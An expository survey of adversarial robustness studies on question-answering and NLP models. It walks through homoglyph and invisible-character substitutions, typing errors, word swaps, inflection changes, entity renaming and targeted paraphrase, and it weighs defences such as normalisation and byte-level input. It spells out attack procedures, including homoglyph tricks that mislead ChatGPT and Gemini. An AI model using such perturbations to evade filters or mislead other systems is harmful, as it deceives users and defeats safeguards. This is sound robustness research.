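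BERT's training may also have helped, since filling in hidden tokens is similar to reading a passage with many unreadable words, whereas ELMo was trained on intact text. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Look-alikes in phishing and spam

Fraudsters used look-alike characters long before anyone tested question-answering models with them. In 2000, someone registered paypaI.com, with a capital "I" in place of the final "l", to collect PayPal customers' passwords. Once web addresses could contain other alphabets, fraudsters could also replace the Latin "a" in "paypal" with a Cyrillic "а" that looks the same. Browsers now often display such an address in Punycode, which uses plain Latin letters and so reveals the substitution. Wu and colleagues trace their character test to work on phishing and spam from 2006 and 2007.

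The Unicode Consortium, which assigns the character numbers, publishes two lists of look-alikes as part of its security guidance. According to *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a study of how GPT models read altered program code, one list contains pairs that fonts are meant to draw with the same shape, and the other contains characters that people often confuse even though fonts are not meant to draw them alike. Wu and colleagues used version 12.1.0 of the list of identical shapes, which explains why their annotators couldn't tell the altered passages from the originals.

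Some characters are invisible. *Fall of Giants* (2021) identifies 24 potentially harmful zero-width characters, including the zero-width space, and describes a phishing method from late 2018. Attackers put such characters in the middle of malicious links, and Microsoft's Office 365 filters did not recognise the links. Messaging networks don't seem to remove these characters. For *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), researchers sent altered messages over SMS and its successor, RCS. Both the invisible characters and the homoglyphs arrived intact and looked the same on Android and iOS.

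### Experiments with visual changes on other tasks

Eger and colleagues tested character changes on four tasks other than reading comprehension: converting spelling to pronunciation, labelling parts of speech, grouping words into phrases, and recognising toxic comments. A program called VIPER replaced each character with a similar-looking one with probability $p$. Most of the replacements are visible, such as letters with accents or superscripts, so they first checked whether people could read the altered text.

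Six people retyped the perturbed sentences as they thought the originals had read. Even with 80% of characters replaced, they got at least 93% of characters right on average. They exactly restored 75% of the sentences perturbed with simple accents, slightly more than the 72.5% of unaltered sentences they copied without mistakes.

The models did far worse. With 40% of characters replaced, all three grammatical taggers fell below 60% of their normal score. Converting spelling to pronunciation was the most fragile task, and replacing 10% of characters reduced performance by 40%. Toxic-comment detection was the least fragile, and its performance fell by 30% only when 90% of characters were replaced. These percentages come from different measures, so they are only roughly comparable.

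Simple accents and more drastic replacements lowered the models' scores by almost the same amount, although people found the accents much easier to read. Visual resemblance makes no difference to a model that receives only numeric character codes, so visibly odd characters would probably have caused about as many errors in the 2021 comparison as the perfect look-alikes did.

Which word is altered matters much more. Eger and colleagues added up a model's probabilities for six kinds of toxicity. Altering an insult in one comment reduced the total from 3.29 to 0.11, while altering "he" in another left it nearly unchanged. When they altered 10% of characters at random, the total fell for 24.1% of toxic comments, and in 55% of those cases an altered word was on a list of just 20 insults.

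In question answering, the counterparts of these insults are the passage words that match the question. A program that replaces a quarter of all characters will alter most of these words by chance, so there is little need to search for them. Choosing the right words becomes important when the program can make only a few changes.

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, allowed only a few character changes per text. They tested models on five tasks: machine translation, toxic-comment detection, named-entity recognition, sentiment analysis and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They used homoglyphs, invisible characters, and control characters that reverse the displayed order of text or delete a neighbouring character from the display, and searched for the most damaging places to put them. A single change significantly reduced the performance of vulnerable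 models, and three changes made most models useless. The attacks also worked on commercial systems from Microsoft and Google.

*Fact-Saboteurs* applies this kind of search to evidence for fact-checking, which is closer to reading comprehension because the program has to match a claim with a sentence. The search often altered the names and main verbs that the claim depended on. A few well-placed homoglyphs would probably also change many SQuAD answers, but none of these experiments tested that.

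### Typing errors

A typing error also changes the character numbers and usually splits a word into unfamiliar tokens. Unlike a homoglyph, it is visible to a reader. The web pages that language models learn from contain many misspelled English words but very few with a stray Cyrillic letter, so a model has some chance to learn what "recieve" means.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe MulTypo, a program they wrote to imitate human typing errors. It replaces a letter with a neighbouring key, inserts or drops a letter, or swaps two adjacent letters if different hands type them. It never changes numbers or the first letter of a word, which people rarely get wrong. English readers judged on average 10 out of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with fewer than 5 for a program that made the same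 kinds of error but ignored the keyboard layout.

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models on five tasks in up to 12 languages. One task, Belebele, tests reading comprehension, but the model picks one of four given answers instead of a span of the passage. The researchers introduced errors equal to 10%, 40% or 70% of the number of words, spread over the passage, question and answer options. Even the highest rate, 0.7 errors per word, is lower than replacing a quarter of the characters, which alters an average of 1.25 letters in a five-letter word.

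At the 10% rate, Alibaba's Qwen models already fell from just over 50% to about 45% on Belebele. For one model, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues also compared three sources of errors. These are its Belebele scores, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi:

| Source of errors | 10% | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MulTypo | 76.58 | 64.90 | 61.85 |
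| Random errors, keyboard ignored | 74.83 | 63.20 | 56.20 |
| Corrections from Wikipedia's edit history | 73.07 | 63.62 | 52.65 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models cope better with realistic errors, perhaps because they met similar ones in training. The first two rows support this, but the third does not. The Wikipedia errors are the only ones made by people, yet at 10% and 70% they did more harm than the random errors. They are an imperfect test, however, because some of the edits replace a word with one of a different meaning. MulTypo's advantage may also have another cause. On mathematical problems at the 70% rate, the model scored 38.8 with MulTypo and 12.0 with random errors. This gap would be easy to explain if the random program damaged numbers that MulTypo protects.

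The effect of typing errors also varied by language. Averaged over all tasks, the 10% rate lowered the Gemma models' scores by 11.9% in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali but slightly improved them in English. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models are most robust in languages with a lot of training data and a Latin alphabet. The Qwen models fit this pattern less well because, although they lost 17.5% in Bengali, they lost slightly less in Russian than in English.

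Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, compared kinds of misspelling. They altered 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in multiple-choice questions and left the answer options intact. Their 12 open models date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 14 billion parameters. On MMLU, the general-knowledge test, the models averaged 59.4% on unaltered questions. Averaging the published scores gives these losses in percentage points:

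| Change to a word | 10% of words | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyped letter | 1.6 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| Missing letter | 1.3 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| Doubled letter | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

A doubled letter did less than half as much harm as a mistyped one. Both usually break up the word's token, so unfamiliar tokens cannot fully explain the harm. A doubled letter leaves all the original letters in place, and a model can apparently often recover the word from them. A homoglyph is more like a mistyped letter, because it replaces the original character with one that has a different code point.

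Kodavali and Singh also altered the stories in MuSR, a test of reasoning about long narratives, which makes it closer to reading comprehension. Microsoft's Phi-4, the best model on the unaltered stories, fell from 50.1% to 40.3% when half the words contained typing errors. Most of the other models started at around 40% and changed little, perhaps because they were already guessing often.

One of their conclusions looks doubtful. They call the two smallest Gemma 2 models particularly robust on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, because both models scored higher with typing errors than at baseline. For one of them, the score rose from 7.35% to 22.17% when 10% of the words contained errors. Misspellings are unlikely to triple a model's score, so something probably went wrong in the baseline run.

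### Look-alikes that ChatGPT and Gemini do not recognise

Large commercial models can often understand text despite plain homoglyph substitutions. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop students from getting homework answers by pasting the problems into a chatbot. Swapping in look-alike characters usually made no difference. ChatGPT and Gemini could answer a textbook question even when nearly every character had changed and people had trouble reading it.

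Alexander and colleagues attribute this to memory, because the questions appear in textbooks and all over the web. When they deleted the word "rational" from a well-known question about rational and irrational numbers, the models put it back without comment. So they turned this habit against the models:

1. They looked for a part of the question that a model fills in from memory.
2. If necessary, they rewrote the question so that a number appears there, for example by changing $x$ to $7x$.
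3. They showed the model various look-alikes of the digit and asked what each one was. They kept one that people can read easily and the model could not identify.
4. They put this character into the question.

Alexander and colleagues altered a question about whether someone can measure out 4 gallons with an 8-gallon jug and two smaller ones. They replaced the "8" with a character that looks like "6", and Gemini still began with an 8-gallon jug. They report that the method worked on all 69 text-only questions they tried, after an average of 1.5 attempts for ChatGPT and 1.7 for Gemini, with about three altered characters per attempt.

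Altering more characters sometimes made the method less effective. In a question about the sum of a series, the researchers replaced four copies of the digit "1" with a look-alike of "7". ChatGPT read the symbol as $\pi$, treated it as a common factor and carried on with the analysis. When the researchers replaced only one of the four, ChatGPT wrote that some symbols had not displayed correctly and solved the textbook series instead.

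The results are weaker evidence about homoglyphs than the success rate suggests, because Alexander and colleagues kept trying until a model failed, up to 12 times for one question. The rate is therefore an error rate after a search. The jug example also changes the question, because a person would read "6-gallon" and solve a different problem. The model is overly stable here, since it still gives the textbook answer. In the example with $7x$, ChatGPT ignored the 7 and proved that $xy$ is irrational. The statement about $7x$ is also true, so only the proof is wrong.

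Memorization would complicate a new homoglyph test on SQuAD. The passages have been online for a decade, and a current model might restore a garbled passage because it has seen the original. Recently written passages would avoid this problem.

### Cleaning the text before the model reads it

A program can also undo the change before the text reaches the model. Boucher and colleagues recommend that language systems clean their input as other software does. Unicode defines four normalisation forms, which make different encodings of the same text identical. Two of them only determine whether a letter such as "é" is stored as one character or as an "e" plus an accent. The other two, NFKC and NFKD, also replace stylistic variants with plain letters.

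None of the four merges letters from different alphabets, because a Cyrillic "о" is not a variant of a Latin "o". Every homoglyph in the physics sentence from the 2021 paper would survive them. To repair those, a program has to replace each character with the Latin letter it resembles:

| Text | After NFKC | After mapping by shape |
|---|---|---|
| ｆｏｒｃｅ (wide letters) | force | force |
| fᵒrce (superscript) | force | possibly a wrong letter |
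| fôrce (accent) | unchanged | force |
| fоrce (Cyrillic "о") | unchanged | force |
| сор (Russian for "litter") | unchanged | cop |

Eger and colleagues tested a program that compared small pictures of characters and replaced any character outside the basic Latin alphabet and punctuation with its closest visual match. On text with simple accents, this restored almost all of the lost performance at every noise level. It did less well on more varied replacements, partly because a superscript letter looks quite different from its full-sized version in a small picture. NFKC handles superscripts correctly, so the two methods complement each other.

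For the 2021 comparison, mapping look-alikes back to the original letters should work almost perfectly, because the passages are in English and a program could apply the public list of look-alikes in reverse. Homoglyphs caused the most errors of the three perturbations, but they are the only one that a lookup table can undo. A table could not be used to work out that "troops" had replaced "forces", for example. An attacker can still get around a published list by choosing characters that are not on it.

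Invisible characters are easier to deal with. BERT's standard tokenizer deletes control and formatting characters before it splits words, so a zero-width space inside "force" does not affect BERT, though it may affect other models.

Cleaning can damage text that really contains several scripts. Eger and colleagues saw a small loss in performance on unperturbed English, because the program corrupted foreign names and words. Mapping by shape would wreck ordinary Russian words, as the last row of the table shows. A more careful program could change only words that mix alphabets. It would repair "fоrce" and leave "сор" alone, but it would miss an English word whose letters had all been replaced, and it would damage legitimate mixtures such as "kΩ" for kilohm.

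Extractive question answering systems can avoid some of the errors that cleaning introduces. If cleaning turns the "ł" in the answer "Maria Skłodowska-Curie" into an "l", a system that returns the cleaned text fails exact match. But the model only has to identify where the answer starts and ends, so the system can copy those characters from the original passage instead. This is simple as long as cleaning replaces each character with exactly one other. NFKC normalization sometimes turns one character into two, and the program then has to track the shifted positions.

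### Models that read bytes or pictures of characters

Another approach drops the vocabulary of word fragments. Computers usually store text as bytes, numbers from 0 to 255, and a model can read these directly. The Latin "force" is 102, 111, 114, 99, 101. With a Cyrillic "о" it becomes 102, 208, 190, 114, 99, 101. This produces no unknown token, the other four letters keep their numbers, and the word is only one byte longer. Google's ByT5, released in 2021, works this way, and in its developers' tests it handled misspelled text better than a comparable model with subword tokens.

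A byte-level model still has to learn that bytes 208 and 190 together can stand for an "o", however, and it has little chance to learn this from English text. ELMo's 256 default characters are the 256 possible bytes, and its standard software splits a Cyrillic letter into two of them. The ELMo model in the 2021 comparison therefore already read bytes, yet homoglyphs reduced its performance more than BERT's. GPT-2's tokens are also built from bytes, which rules out unknown tokens, but even light character noise changed its output a great deal in Chan and colleagues' experiment. The pronunciation model whose performance fell fastest in Eger and colleagues' tests also read single characters.

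Besides taking different input, ELMo is older and smaller than BERT and was trained on less text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of byte-level input. It does show that access to every character is not enough if the model has never learned what the foreign characters stand for.

Eger and colleagues tried to give models information about what characters look like. They drew each character on a 24-by-24 pixel grid and used the 576 brightness values as its embedding, so that characters with similar shapes start with similar embeddings. This helped considerably with predicting pronunciation but slightly lowered scores on assigning grammatical labels and identifying phrases. Combining these embeddings with training on perturbed text worked better than either method alone.

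They tested this mainly on accents, superscripts and other visible variants. Perfect homoglyphs should be easier. If the font draws the Latin and Cyrillic "o" identically, their pictures contain the same 576 values, and the model receives the same input for either spelling of "force".

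## Nearest-neighbour word swaps and confident errors

Unlike a word containing a homoglyph, a swapped-in word such as "troops" is ordinary English, so its spelling doesn't show that it is a replacement. How much a swap changes a sentence depends on which words GloVe places close together.

### Synonyms, opposites and siblings

GloVe counts how often each word occurs within a few words of every other word in billions of words of text. It then adjusts the embeddings until the dot product for any two words roughly matches the logarithm of the number of times they occur together, after a correction for how common each word is. Two words end up close together if they tend to occur near the same words, even if they never occur side by side.

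Synonyms occur in similar company, but so do opposites, since people describe expensive and inexpensive hotels in much the same words. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, list the nearest neighbours of three words in GloVe, before and after a correction of their own:

| Word | Neighbours in GloVe | Neighbours after the correction |
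|---|---|---|
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

If the first word in each list is the closest, a swap replaces "expensive" with a synonym, "east" with its opposite and "British" with another member of the same category. Counter-fitting corrects this by using dictionaries to push known opposites apart and pull known synonyms together, while keeping other words near their old neighbours. It raised the correlation between GloVe distances and human ratings of similarity from 0.41 to 0.58. Some of the neighbours it leaves, such as "London" and "BBC", are not synonyms of the original word.

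A small example shows how a program finds the nearest neighbour. One common measure is the cosine distance between two embeddings $u$ and $v$:

$$d(u, v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

The dot product is divided by the lengths of both embeddings, so only their directions matter. Real GloVe embeddings have dozens or hundreds of numbers. Suppose they had two, and "expensive" were (4, 3), which has length 5:

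| Word | Invented embedding | Cosine distance from "expensive" | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| inexpensive | (3, 4) | 1 − 24/25 = 0.04 | 1.41 |
| costly | (8, 6) | 1 − 50/50 = 0 | 5 |
| dear | (0, 5) | 1 − 15/25 = 0.40 | 4.47 |

The program would pick "costly" by cosine distance and "inexpensive" by straight-line distance. "Dear" also means expensive, but it is far away on both measures. This might also be true in practice, because "dear" so often opens a letter. Stanford NLP, the group that released GloVe, recommends either measure. Winston Wu and colleagues don't say which one they used.

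Their physics sentence contains three swaps, which fail for different reasons. "Troops" matches the military sense of "forces", not the physical one. "Referred" is close in meaning to "described", but "is referred by detailed treatment" is ungrammatical. "Insects" is only associated with "microscopic", not similar in meaning, presumably because texts about tiny creatures use both words. It also puts a noun where the sentence needs an adjective.

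Jia and Liang's AddSent method uses the same operation to change the meaning, but with a little more care. It searches the 100 nearest words for one with the same part of speech. Wu and colleagues describe no such check, and they don't exempt names or numbers outside the answer. If their program changed "1880" to "1881" in the passage about Tesla, the passage would no longer support an answer to the question about where he moved in 1880.

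### Computing a model's confidence

An error is more harmful if the model assigns the wrong answer a high probability, because a system that withholds doubtful answers will let it through. Wu and colleagues therefore measured confidence as well as errors. They used entropy, which is zero if all the probability is on one word and highest if every word in the passage is equally likely. Dividing by the highest possible value gives the normalised entropy of a distribution $p$ over $n$ words:

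$$H_n(p) = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i$$

A model has one distribution for the start of the answer, $s$, and another for the end, $e$. Its confidence is one minus the mean of the two normalised entropies:

$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{H_n(s) + H_n(e)}{2}$$

Take the four-word passage "Gravity makes rain fall" and the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", with these invented probabilities:

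| | Gravity | makes | rain | fall | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| End | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.23 |

The entropy of the start distribution, in bits, is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 1.157. The highest possible value for four words is 2, so the normalised entropy is 0.58. The same steps give 0.23 for the end distribution, and the model's confidence is about 0.59.

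The AllenNLP software reports all these probabilities for BiDAF with ELMo, but the BERT software reported only those of the chosen start and end words, here 0.7 and 0.9. Wu and colleagues therefore assumed a flat distribution, which shares the remaining probability equally among the other words. In the example, this changes the start distribution to 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The normalised entropies rise to 0.68 and 0.31, and confidence falls to 0.50, although the model and its answer are the same.

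The approximation can only lower confidence, because splitting the remaining probability equally gives the highest entropy for a fixed top probability. The effect can be large in a longer passage. Suppose a model gives each of two words in a 122-word passage a 50% probability of being the start of the answer, and does the same for the end. Its confidence is 0.86 from the full distributions and 0.36 from the flat approximation.

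Wu and colleagues report that BERT was less confident in its wrong answers than the ELMo model, and call this ideal. But they computed BERT's confidence using an approximation that they did not use for the ELMo model, so the difference may come from the calculation. Comparing perturbations within one model is safer because the confidence formula stays the same.

### Why a plausible word misleads

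Homoglyphs caused the most uncertainty in models trained on clean text, while word swaps caused the most high-confidence errors in models trained on perturbed text. Wu and colleagues conclude that changing words is the way to make a model confidently wrong.

An invented passage and question show why this could be true: "The east gate leads to the harbour and the west gate leads to the market." "Where does the east gate lead?" If "east" contains a Cyrillic letter, the question no longer matches the first half of the sentence well, and it never matched the second half. The probability spreads over "harbour" and "market", so confidence drops even if the model still picks the right answer.

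Suppose a program swaps "east" for "west" and "west" for "east". The new sentence is grammatical, every word is familiar, and the second half matches the question. A model will answer "market" with high confidence, and the scorer will mark it wrong because the reference answer is still "harbour".

A person would also answer "market". Some high-confidence errors may well therefore be correct readings of a changed passage, since about a third of the word-swapped passages lost their meaning. Other swaps mislead only a model. A reader can tell that "troops" doesn't belong in a physics passage, but a model that relies on matching words might connect it to a question about soldiers.

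A model trained on perturbed text can learn to read look-alike characters, because each one almost always stands for the same letter. Word swaps are harder to undo, since "troops" in a training passage may be a replacement or the original word. The model can learn to rely less on single words, but not to recover the word that was replaced.

The finding is also about the number of high-confidence errors. After training on perturbed text, word swaps cause more errors than any other perturbation, so they could produce the most high-confidence errors even if their errors were no more confident than those caused by homoglyphs.

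Homoglyph errors also became confident after some kinds of training on homoglyphs. Wu and colleagues plotted the confidence of BERT's wrong answers on homoglyph passages. If none or half of the training passages contained homoglyphs, confidence ranged from 0 to 1. If all of them did, or if the researchers added the perturbed passages to the clean ones, it was above 0.8. With the flat approximation and a 122-word passage, a confidence of 0.8 means that the chosen start and end words each have a probability of about 88%. Strings therefore seem to raise uncertainty only while they are unfamiliar, and a system that withholds low-confidence answers would lose much of its protection after such training.

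### Predicting errors from the question and passage

Wu and colleagues also examined which questions the models got wrong. On SQuAD, questions starting with "when" or "how" were easiest under every perturbation. Most of the "how" questions were "how many" or "how much", and a passage usually contains few dates or numbers to choose from. Wrong answers were usually still of the right type.

Longer answers from a model were more often wrong, which is partly to be expected because a long span has more ways to miss an exact match. Passages with errors were also slightly harder to read. Their median school-grade level was 13.0 against 12.9 on SQuAD, a negligible difference, and 17.5 against 17.1 on TriviaQA. Question and passage length made no visible difference.

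Their classifier for predicting errors used XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, and received the question type, the three lengths, the readability score and the amount of perturbed text in the model's training. The averaged F1 here is simply the share of correct predictions and has nothing to do with overlapping words. The baseline always predicts a correct answer, the more common outcome in all six cases:

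| Model and perturbation | Baseline | Classifier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, homoglyphs | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| ELMo, word swaps | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| ELMo, paraphrases | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| BERT, homoglyphs | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| BERT, word swaps | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| BERT, paraphrases | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Only the first gain is large, because the clean-trained ELMo model got about three-quarters of the homoglyph questions wrong, while the three versions trained on homoglyphs got most of them right. A rule that ignores the questions and passages, and simply predicts an error for the clean-trained model and a correct answer for the others, is right 70% of the time by the published error counts. The classifier has the same accuracy, so question type, answer length and readability add nothing measurable.

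This undermines the claim in the paper's abstract that question type and answer length are the best predictors of errors. The claim rests partly on importance scores, which show how much the classifier relied on each feature. If the classifier barely beats a constant guess, the features it relied on most aren't useful predictors either. The test probably also overstated the classifier's performance, because the data seem to include each question four times, once per training setting, and a random split puts copies of the same question in both the training and test parts.

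The features may still be related to errors. Suppose one type of question has an error rate of 10% and another has 40%. Predicting "correct" is the best guess for both, so knowing the type doesn't improve the score. The results are compatible with such differences, which would help to rank questions by risk, but they don't show that these features can be used to tell which answers will be wrong.

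### Changing only the inflection

Other researchers have looked for word changes that are less likely to change the answer, such as keeping the word but changing its ending. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020), in *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations*, changed endings because many second-language and dialect speakers vary them. Their program, Morpheus, goes through the nouns, verbs and adjectives of a text one at a time, tries each word's other forms and keeps the one that most increases the model's error. For example, "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" becomes "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?"

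A random version of the program, which picks the forms without consulting the model, shows how much of the damage comes from the search. These are F1 scores on the answerable questions of SQuAD 2.0, which are comparable to the original SQuAD:

| Model | Unperturbed | Random forms | Morpheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF with GloVe | 78.67 | 74.00 | 53.94 |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 80.90 | 76.81 | 62.17 |
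| BERT | 93.14 | 90.90 | 82.79 |
| BERT trained to decline unanswerable questions | 81.19 | 74.13 | 57.47 |

BERT's F1 fell by 2.2 points with random forms and by 10.4 points with forms chosen by Morpheus's search. Much of the extra loss was specific to the model under attack. When Tan and colleagues tested BERT on the examples that Morpheus had found for BiDAF with GloVe, its F1 was 89.67, only 1.2 points lower than with random forms.

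The last row shows a drawback of letting a model decline to answer. Awkward grammar doesn't make a question unanswerable, but this version of BERT often responded as if it did. For the question about the suspended team, it went from answering "2018" to giving no answer.

Tan and colleagues also showed 130 of the most damaging SQuAD examples to crowdworkers. In about 93% of ratings, workers thought the altered text was at least somewhat likely to mean the same as the original. Native speakers of American English gave such ratings 84% of the time. Changing inflections therefore preserves meaning more often than nearest-neighbour swaps do, even after a search that favours damaging changes. The comparison is inexact, however, because raters judged how likely it was that the inflection changes kept the meaning, but simply whether the swaps did.

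### Renaming the answer

In *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021) altered only the answer, which the 2021 comparison never changed. If the answer was a person, organisation or place, their program replaced the name throughout the passage, the question and the reference answer. The new passage may be false, but it still describes who did what, so a reader can answer from it as before.

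The program drew the new names at random from the answers to other test questions, from databases of real names, or from strings such as "Uqlcs". The researchers averaged the results over five random draws. These are BERT's exact-match scores on the questions whose answers could be renamed:

| Dataset | Original | Names from other answers | Names from databases | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
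| SQuAD | 81.2 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| HotpotQA | 60.0 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 49.5 |
| TriviaQA | 73.4 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 25.4 |

On SQuAD, even swapping in a meaningless string lowered BERT's score by only 4.3 points. BERT mostly found the answer from the surrounding words. On TriviaQA, swapping in an ordinary name from a database lowered the score by 23 points. The drop was largest for place names, from 76.4 to 40.1.

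The columns separate two causes of the drops. Names from other answers are as familiar as the originals, so the first 14.4 points lost on TriviaQA occur because the model can no longer use what it learned about the particular person or place. A model that has learned that Jack Higgins is a British author can pick his name without using the passage. The further drops come from using kinds of names that were rare in training.

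Yan and colleagues blame the performance loss on how TriviaQA pairs questions with documents, because a model trained on passages without evidence learns to rely on names. That is plausible, but the test has the same flaw. If a document lacks the evidence, a person couldn't find the renamed answer in it either, so part of the loss comes from questions that only outside knowledge could answer.

In a hand check of 30 TriviaQA examples for each type of name, 87% to 97% of the substitutions were correct.

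A larger model didn't help much. On TriviaQA, the large BERT fell from 76.3 to 52.6 with names from a database, about as far as the smaller one. SpanBERT, which learns by filling in whole missing phrases, did better. With random strings, it scored 51.9, twice BERT's score. Names from China lowered BERT's score on questions about people to 44.8, compared with 54.6 for American names.

Siro and Ajayi (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models to Low Resource Entity Renaming*, put African names into SQuAD 2.0 and got partly different results. Large models handled the new names better than small ones, and names of people were the hardest type. The two studies used different names and datasets, so neither shows whether size helps or which names are hardest in general.

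### Synonyms for the words that matter

A random swap often changes a word that has nothing to do with the question. In *TASA*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2022) first checked which words a model needs. When they removed the content words, apart from names, that the sentence containing the answer shares with the question, BERT's F1 on SQuAD fell by 16.7 points. Removing the shared names lowered F1 by only 4.2 points. F1 fell by just 1.8 points when they deleted everything in the sentence except the shared content words and the answer.

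This last result makes BERT seem slightly less dependent on the other words than it is, because deleting most of a sentence also deletes most of the wrong answers in it. But when only the shared grammatical words remained, such as "the" and "in", F1 fell by 22.3, so BERT clearly relies mostly on the content words.

TASA (Twin Answer Sentences Attack) works in two steps. First, it takes the words that the answer sentence shares with the question and replaces them with synonyms from two dictionaries, so that "investigated" becomes "looked into". It ranks these words by how much hiding each one lowers the probability of the correct answer, and keeps the five most damaging versions of the text after each replacement. Then it adds a distractor sentence with the original words but different names and a different answer. Together, the two steps lowered BERT's F1 from 88.23 to 50.87 and that of a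 large SpanBERT from 94.00 to 65.50.

The synonyms alone lowered BERT's score to 67.68. TextFooler, which may replace any word in the passage with a neighbour from counter-fitted embeddings, lowered it only to 78.18. The gap is smaller than it looks because each average covers only the questions for which the program produced an altered passage. Of the 10,570 questions, the synonym step altered passages for 5,646 and TextFooler for 7,919. If BERT scores its usual 88.23 on the remaining questions, the averages over the whole set are about 77 and 81.

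Human readers thought that TASA preserved the answer in 79.1% of cases and TextFooler in 79.9%. A third method, T3, reached only 85.9%, even though it just adds a sentence and leaves the original passage intact. Most of the cases in which the answer seemed to be lost may therefore reflect ordinary disagreement among the 63 annotators, who were not experts.

The experiments used different versions of BERT and different scores, so only large differences mean much. Still, the results on SQuAD can be set side by side:

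| Change to words | Choice of change | Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest GloVe neighbours, 25% of the passage | Random | Exact match | 83.6 | 71.8 |
| Other inflections | Random | F1 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| New name for the answer | Random | Exact match | 81.2 | 78.8 |
| Other inflections | Search | F1 | 93.1 | 82.8 |
| Synonyms anywhere (TextFooler) | Search | F1 | 88.2 | 78.2 |
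| Synonyms for shared words (TASA, first step) | Search | F1 | 88.2 | 67.7 |

Random GloVe swaps lowered scores about five times as much as random inflections or new names, and about as much as TextFooler, which searches for harmful replacements. BERT seems to cope fairly well with random word changes as long as the sentence keeps its meaning. A good part of the 11.8 points lost to GloVe swaps probably comes from swaps that change the meaning, such as the one involving "insects". However, the tests also differ in the share of words changed, which none of the researchers held constant.

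### Substitutes that fit the sentence

BERT is trained to fill in hidden words, so it can generate replacements that suit the sentence, which GloVe can't. *Deceiving Question-Answering Models* (2024) describes QA-Attack, which scores each word in the passage by how much attention the model gives it and how much removing it changes the result. It then hides the highest-scoring words and uses BERT to fill them in.

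This should avoid "insects conservative troops", because BERT takes the surrounding words into account, but it doesn't guarantee a synonym. If a program hides "expensive" in "The hotel was expensive", "cheap" fits the gap just as well. Opposites are therefore still a problem, since BERT also learns from the contexts in which words appear. BAE and CLARE fill gaps in this way too, and people labelled their altered reviews with accuracy little better than chance.

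Unlike gap-filling models, larger language models can follow an instruction to preserve the meaning. Kostić and colleagues used Llama 3.3 to choose synonyms for SQuAD, and these lowered newer models' F1 scores by only about one point more than random inflections lowered BERT's.

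## Paraphrased passages and paraphrased questions

A paraphrase can change the structure of a sentence as well as its words. Researchers have paraphrased both the passage and the question. A typical SQuAD question is about ten words long, so a small change affects a large share of the words a model has to match.

### Why plain paraphrasing added so few errors

In the 2021 comparison, paraphrased passages added only 34 errors for BERT, largely because the program skipped any sentence that contained the answer. The sentences it did rewrite may not have changed much either. Kajiwara (2019), in *Negative Lexically Constrained Decoding for Paraphrase Generation*, points out that a paraphraser built like a translation program can copy most of a sentence and still produce a good one, whereas a program that translates Czech into English has to replace every word. In one of Kajiwara's examples, a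 program asked to make "mama so ugly, she scares buzzards off of a meat wagon" more formal only added the missing "is".

The paraphraser in the 2021 comparison treated the physics sentence in much the same way. The paraphrase keeps 13 of the original's 18 words and mainly changes "connection" to "link" and "by detailed treatment with" to "in detail by". A question about microscopic conservative forces would still match the new sentence word for word. Winston Wu and colleagues conclude that plain paraphrasing wasn't aggressive enough.

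### Forbidding the words a model relies on

They then tried targeted paraphrase, which forces the paraphraser to avoid the words that matter most to the model. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original passage, and record its answer and its confidence.
2. Delete one word from the passage and run the model again. Put the word back and repeat this for every other word.
3. Rank the words. A word ranks high if deleting it lowers the model's confidence in a correct answer or raises its confidence in a wrong one.
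4. Give the top five words to the paraphraser as forbidden words, and generate a paraphrase without them.

In an example with invented numbers, a model is asked what Maria Curie was the first female recipient of and answers "Nobel Prize" with a confidence of 0.90. Deleting "recipient" from the passage lowers the confidence to 0.55, while deleting "international" lowers it to 0.89, so probably only "recipient" goes on the forbidden list.

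For a passage of 122 words, the ranking takes 123 runs of the model. The search ends there, since Wu and colleagues don't describe generating several paraphrases and keeping the most damaging one. The resulting error rate therefore lies somewhere between the effect of noise and that of a full search.

The last step works because the paraphraser writes a sentence one word at a time, keeping a short list of the most promising beginnings. If the experimenter forbids a word, the program drops every beginning that contains it and uses the next-best wording. The paraphraser that Wu and colleagues used, from Hu, Khayrallah and colleagues (2019), accepts both forbidden and required phrases. Kajiwara forbade words to fix the copying problem. With informal words forbidden, the sentence about "mama" began "The mother is so unattractive that she scares buzzards". Kajiwara also found that forbidding too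 many words makes the paraphrases worse.

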